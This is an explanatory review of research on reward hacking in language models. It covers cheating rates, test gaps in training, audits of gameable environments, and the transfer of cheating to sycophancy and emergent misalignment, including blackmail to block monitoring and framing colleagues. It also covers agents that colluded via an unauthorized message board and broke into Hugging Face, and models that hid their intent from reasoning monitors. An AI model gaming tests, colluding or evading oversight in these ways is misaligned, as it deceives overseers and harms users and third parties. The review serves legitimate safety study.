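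Anthropic has looked for test awareness in the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that a judge found signs of this awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The percentages therefore can't be used to correct a cheating rate, but they make it risky to assume that a model behaves the same way outside a test.

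In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarifies how the card's honeypot test, which offers the model a planted shortcut, relates to the model's training. This matters because a model may avoid a shortcut that resembles its training tasks but take a different one. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly, which makes it harder to compare its results with those of other developers.

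Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ran many models through the same 25 scenarios, which makes the models easier to compare, and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

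Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include careless or harmful actions that don't involve deceiving a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The Gemini result covers only one model, though it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro's high rates in the tests by Roth and colleagues. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a highly capable model can take few shortcuts in a given set of scenarios. Whether it would take as few in ordinary work depends partly on how well it recognized the scenarios as tests.

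## How reward hacking is learned and whether it carries over to new tasks

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly by reinforcement learning, took far more shortcuts than DeepSeek-V3. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning on code rewards any program that passes the tests, including wrong programs that a faulty test accepts. Developers can repair the test if a model has learned only the trick that one faulty test allows, but a model that has learned to get a high score by any available route may also cheat on tests that nobody has examined.

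### How tests train a model

Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization, or a close variant. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. The software runs the tests and gives each program a reward, such as 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
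4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average programs more probable and below-average ones less probable.

The direction and strength of the adjustment depend on each program's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The visible tests for the earlier leap-year function check only 2000, 2023 and 2024. Suppose the model writes eight programs. Two contain the full rule, four return `year % 4 == 0`, and two crash. Six programs pass, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program has an advantage of +0.58, whether it is right or wrong, and each crashing one has −1.73. Four of the six passing programs use the wrong rule, so that rule receives two-thirds of the total positive advantage.

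Adding a test for 1900 reverses this. Only the two correct programs now pass, and each gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other six get −0.58 each.

A weak test does the most harm when every program that passes is wrong, because the model then has no correct program to learn from. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on MBPP. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed a stronger set of tests.

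### Random errors and permanent gaps

Training can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and varied the share of faulty results. With probability p, the software inverted every test result for a whole group of programs, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. Inverting the results also reverses the sign of every advantage, so on average

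expected advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

At p = 0.3, the average adjustment still points in the right direction but is only 40% as strong as it should be. At p = 0.5, right and wrong adjustments cancel out.

Without errors, the trained model scored 89.0% on problems kept out of training. Its score stayed within 1 point of that at every tested error rate up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at a 20% error rate could be as large as 2.9 points.

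Real gaps in tests are systematic. A leap-year test that omits 1900 accepts the same wrong program every time, so the errors never cancel out. To measure the effect of such gaps, Zhang trained two copies of each model on the same 250 tasks. One copy earned rewards from MBPP's original set of about three tests per task, and the other from about 105 generated tests per task.

During training, the weaker tests gave Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters 8.4 points more reward than the stronger tests. But on new tasks, the versions trained with weaker and stronger tests differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests rose only from 14.5% to 15.2% during training, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The weak tests therefore seem to have left existing mistakes uncorrected rather than taught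 the model to exploit the tests.

The stronger tests also gave wrong results. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the generated ones, and only 48% were really wrong. The others failed for reasons that included invalid test inputs and time limits.

These models are tiny by current standards, the tasks are short, and training lasted only 400 steps. A more capable model might find gaps that these models missed.

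### Auditing training environments

To find out how often tests accept wrong work, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, Astropy and Django. The audit had three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the project's own fix. It then wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
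2. Software ran the patches that the model was most confident about.
3. Rajan compared each passing patch with the project's fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, lacked the third stage and reported that 28.6% of the tasks could be gamed. Rajan added this stage in a later version and found that three of the 14 suspect tasks had passed only with what was essentially the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. The remaining exploits included an Astropy patch that detected two particular test functions and behaved differently when they were running.

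Given the same instructions, the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 57.8% of the tasks, or 32.0% when it saw none of the project's fix. Tests that are adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for a stronger one. Because both models were told to cheat, the rates measure their ability to cheat, not their willingness.

A patch can behave differently from the project's fix and still be correct. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. SWE-bench Verified is mainly a benchmark, but developers use R2E-Gym for training, and Sonnet 4 gamed between two and four of 16 tasks there.

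Rajan also looked for wrong fixes in existing training data. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, trained it on 5,016 recorded agent runs that they had kept because the patches passed the tests. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the bug report described. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the other differences mostly harmless. One of the wrong fixes recognized the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a stored table.

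The same method flagged 5.4% of the patches checked in R2E-Gym's training data as wrong, and 2.3% of those in a newer NVIDIA dataset. No person checked these verdicts, and two reviewing models disagreed on some of them. Most of the wrong patches probably weren't deliberate cheating, but even a small share of cheating in the training data can have a large effect.

### From one trick to others

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, a correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it could instead change the target to 15 and submit 3 + 5 + 7. A run counts as cheating if it passes the test but doesn't solve the original problem.

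Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these turned out to be cheats. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, now cheated in over 96% of their final answers.

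The researchers then trained three smaller models on 2,000 solutions each, varying the share of cheating solutions to separate their effect from that of the amount of data. The table shows approximate cheating rates after reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |

With more cheating examples, all three models started cheating sooner, and two of them ended up cheating more. The effect of model size is less clear. In the experiment with 1.2% cheating examples, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time, far less than the larger Qwen models, but Llama 3.1 8B, though larger than both, hardly cheated at all.

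The examples also influenced which trick a model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead.

Khalifa and colleagues next tested the larger models on HumanEval. They showed them up to three tests per problem and held out the rest, then used a judging model to look for programs that stored the answers to the visible tests. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned to cheat by rewriting a test or a problem, but on HumanEval they copied the test answers instead, which suggests that they had learned something more general than one way of cheating.

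However, this measure can also rise if a model gets worse at solving tasks honestly. Suppose 57 honest programs and three cheats pass the visible tests, a cheating rate of 5%. If only 12 honest programs pass after training, the same three cheats make the rate 20%. This could have happened here, since some models stopped solving number problems they had solved earlier in training.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested transfer with a wider range of exploits, fine-tuning models on 13 types and testing them on 13 others. The task descriptions contained hints about each flaw. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B could both apply what they had learned to the new exploits, each finding about 35% of them when asked to look. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Qwen is the larger model, so model family seems to have mattered more than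 size.

Cheating can also spread beyond code. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Flattering a user and fooling a test share no technique, so a specific trick cannot explain the transfer. The model may have learned a general aim to score well, or the new training may have weakened what it had previously learned about honesty.

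### From cheating to other harmful behaviour

Some researchers have found that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks also misbehave where they have no test to pass. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. The best-known study is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers taught models about several exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where those exploits worked. The models learned to cheat, and in unrelated evaluations they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

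*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. Most of the examples in that dataset were deliberate cheats, compared with only 1.2% of those in the o4-mini data. The experiment therefore shows that training on cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not that this would happen in ordinary training.

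In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main part of Anthropic's experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests and told the model about two ways to get past the tests. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. In one of the later evaluations, a model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed. In another, it could invent a financial violation by a colleague to increase its own influence.

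The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these evaluations than models trained on the same problems with the flaws repaired. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned it. Permission may help because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so it doesn't also learn to act like someone who breaks rules.

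Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

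A second set of documents was more successful. It linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model did not already make. After the model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions more often, but learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. This supports the view that what carries over depends partly on what a model already associates with cheating. It also seems easier to create a new association than to remove an existing one.

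The UK AI Security Institute found a less consistent effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes of each of two open model families, Olmo and GPT-OSS. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, but GPT-OSS 120B became barely more misaligned. The table shows the results for Olmo. The average covers six evaluations, including the one about framing a colleague. The first two rows come from runs chosen for their high misalignment, so they are not typical.

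| Model | Source of knowledge about exploits | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents, two runs | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents, two runs | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

Misalignment did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger model was more misaligned than the smaller one when the prompt described the exploits, but less misaligned when it had learned about them from documents. The smaller model's results are harder to interpret, because a version of it that could not cheat became somewhat more misaligned too.

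Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. On two evaluations, the highest rates of misalignment came from models trained with such prompts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model only once with each prompt, so Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are stronger evidence. But those five runs all used one model and one set of problems, so it is unclear how widely the method works.

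### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

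Within hours, the agents had found a general way to obtain the test's answers. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to more computers. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

This behaviour looks more like a general aim to score well than a learned trick, since the agents were investigating a scorer they did not understand. However, the test required them to exploit software, which already directed them towards hacking. The investigators inferred motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

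The investigation focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July, and its agreement with OpenAI limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the attack. It did not examine how the models were trained. OpenAI has separately reported that agents used unauthorized message boards during training from May onwards, but that report does not establish that earlier rewards for cheating caused the attack.

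### Comparing remedies

Repairing the tests removes the reward for cheating but is hard to do well. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote rejected the project's own correct fix. A judging model classified seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan later required each new test to accept the correct fix and reject the wrong one, and found such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM's training data.

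Engineers spent 404 hours correcting or removing tasks for the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 could still game 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Stronger tests may also do little to improve a model's skill. In Zhang's experiment, they improved results on new tasks by only 0.2 points.

In another approach, Khalifa and colleagues checked the o4-mini solutions with a test that the model could not edit, and removed the ones that cheated before training. Qwen2.5-7B then almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the number problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried.

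They also tested a penalty during reinforcement learning for a model that had already seen the cheating examples. A cheating solution earned a reward of 1 − p instead of 1, with p between 0.25 and 0.75. The penalty brought cheating below 20% while honest success continued to improve. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. But even at p = 0.75, a cheating solution earned 0.25 while an honest failure earned nothing, so the model still got more reward by cheating on problems it could not solve.

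Changing the instructions was less reliable. Telling the model not to alter the tests also brought cheating below 20%, but the rate of honest solutions settled near 40% with a mild warning and fell to zero with a strict one. Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to cheat during training. The model rarely cheated once the researchers removed that permission, but its rate of honest solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered. Inoculation may be more useful for preventing other harmful behaviour than for teaching a model to solve problems honestly.

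Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal cheating, but Khalifa and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which further training led a model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat.
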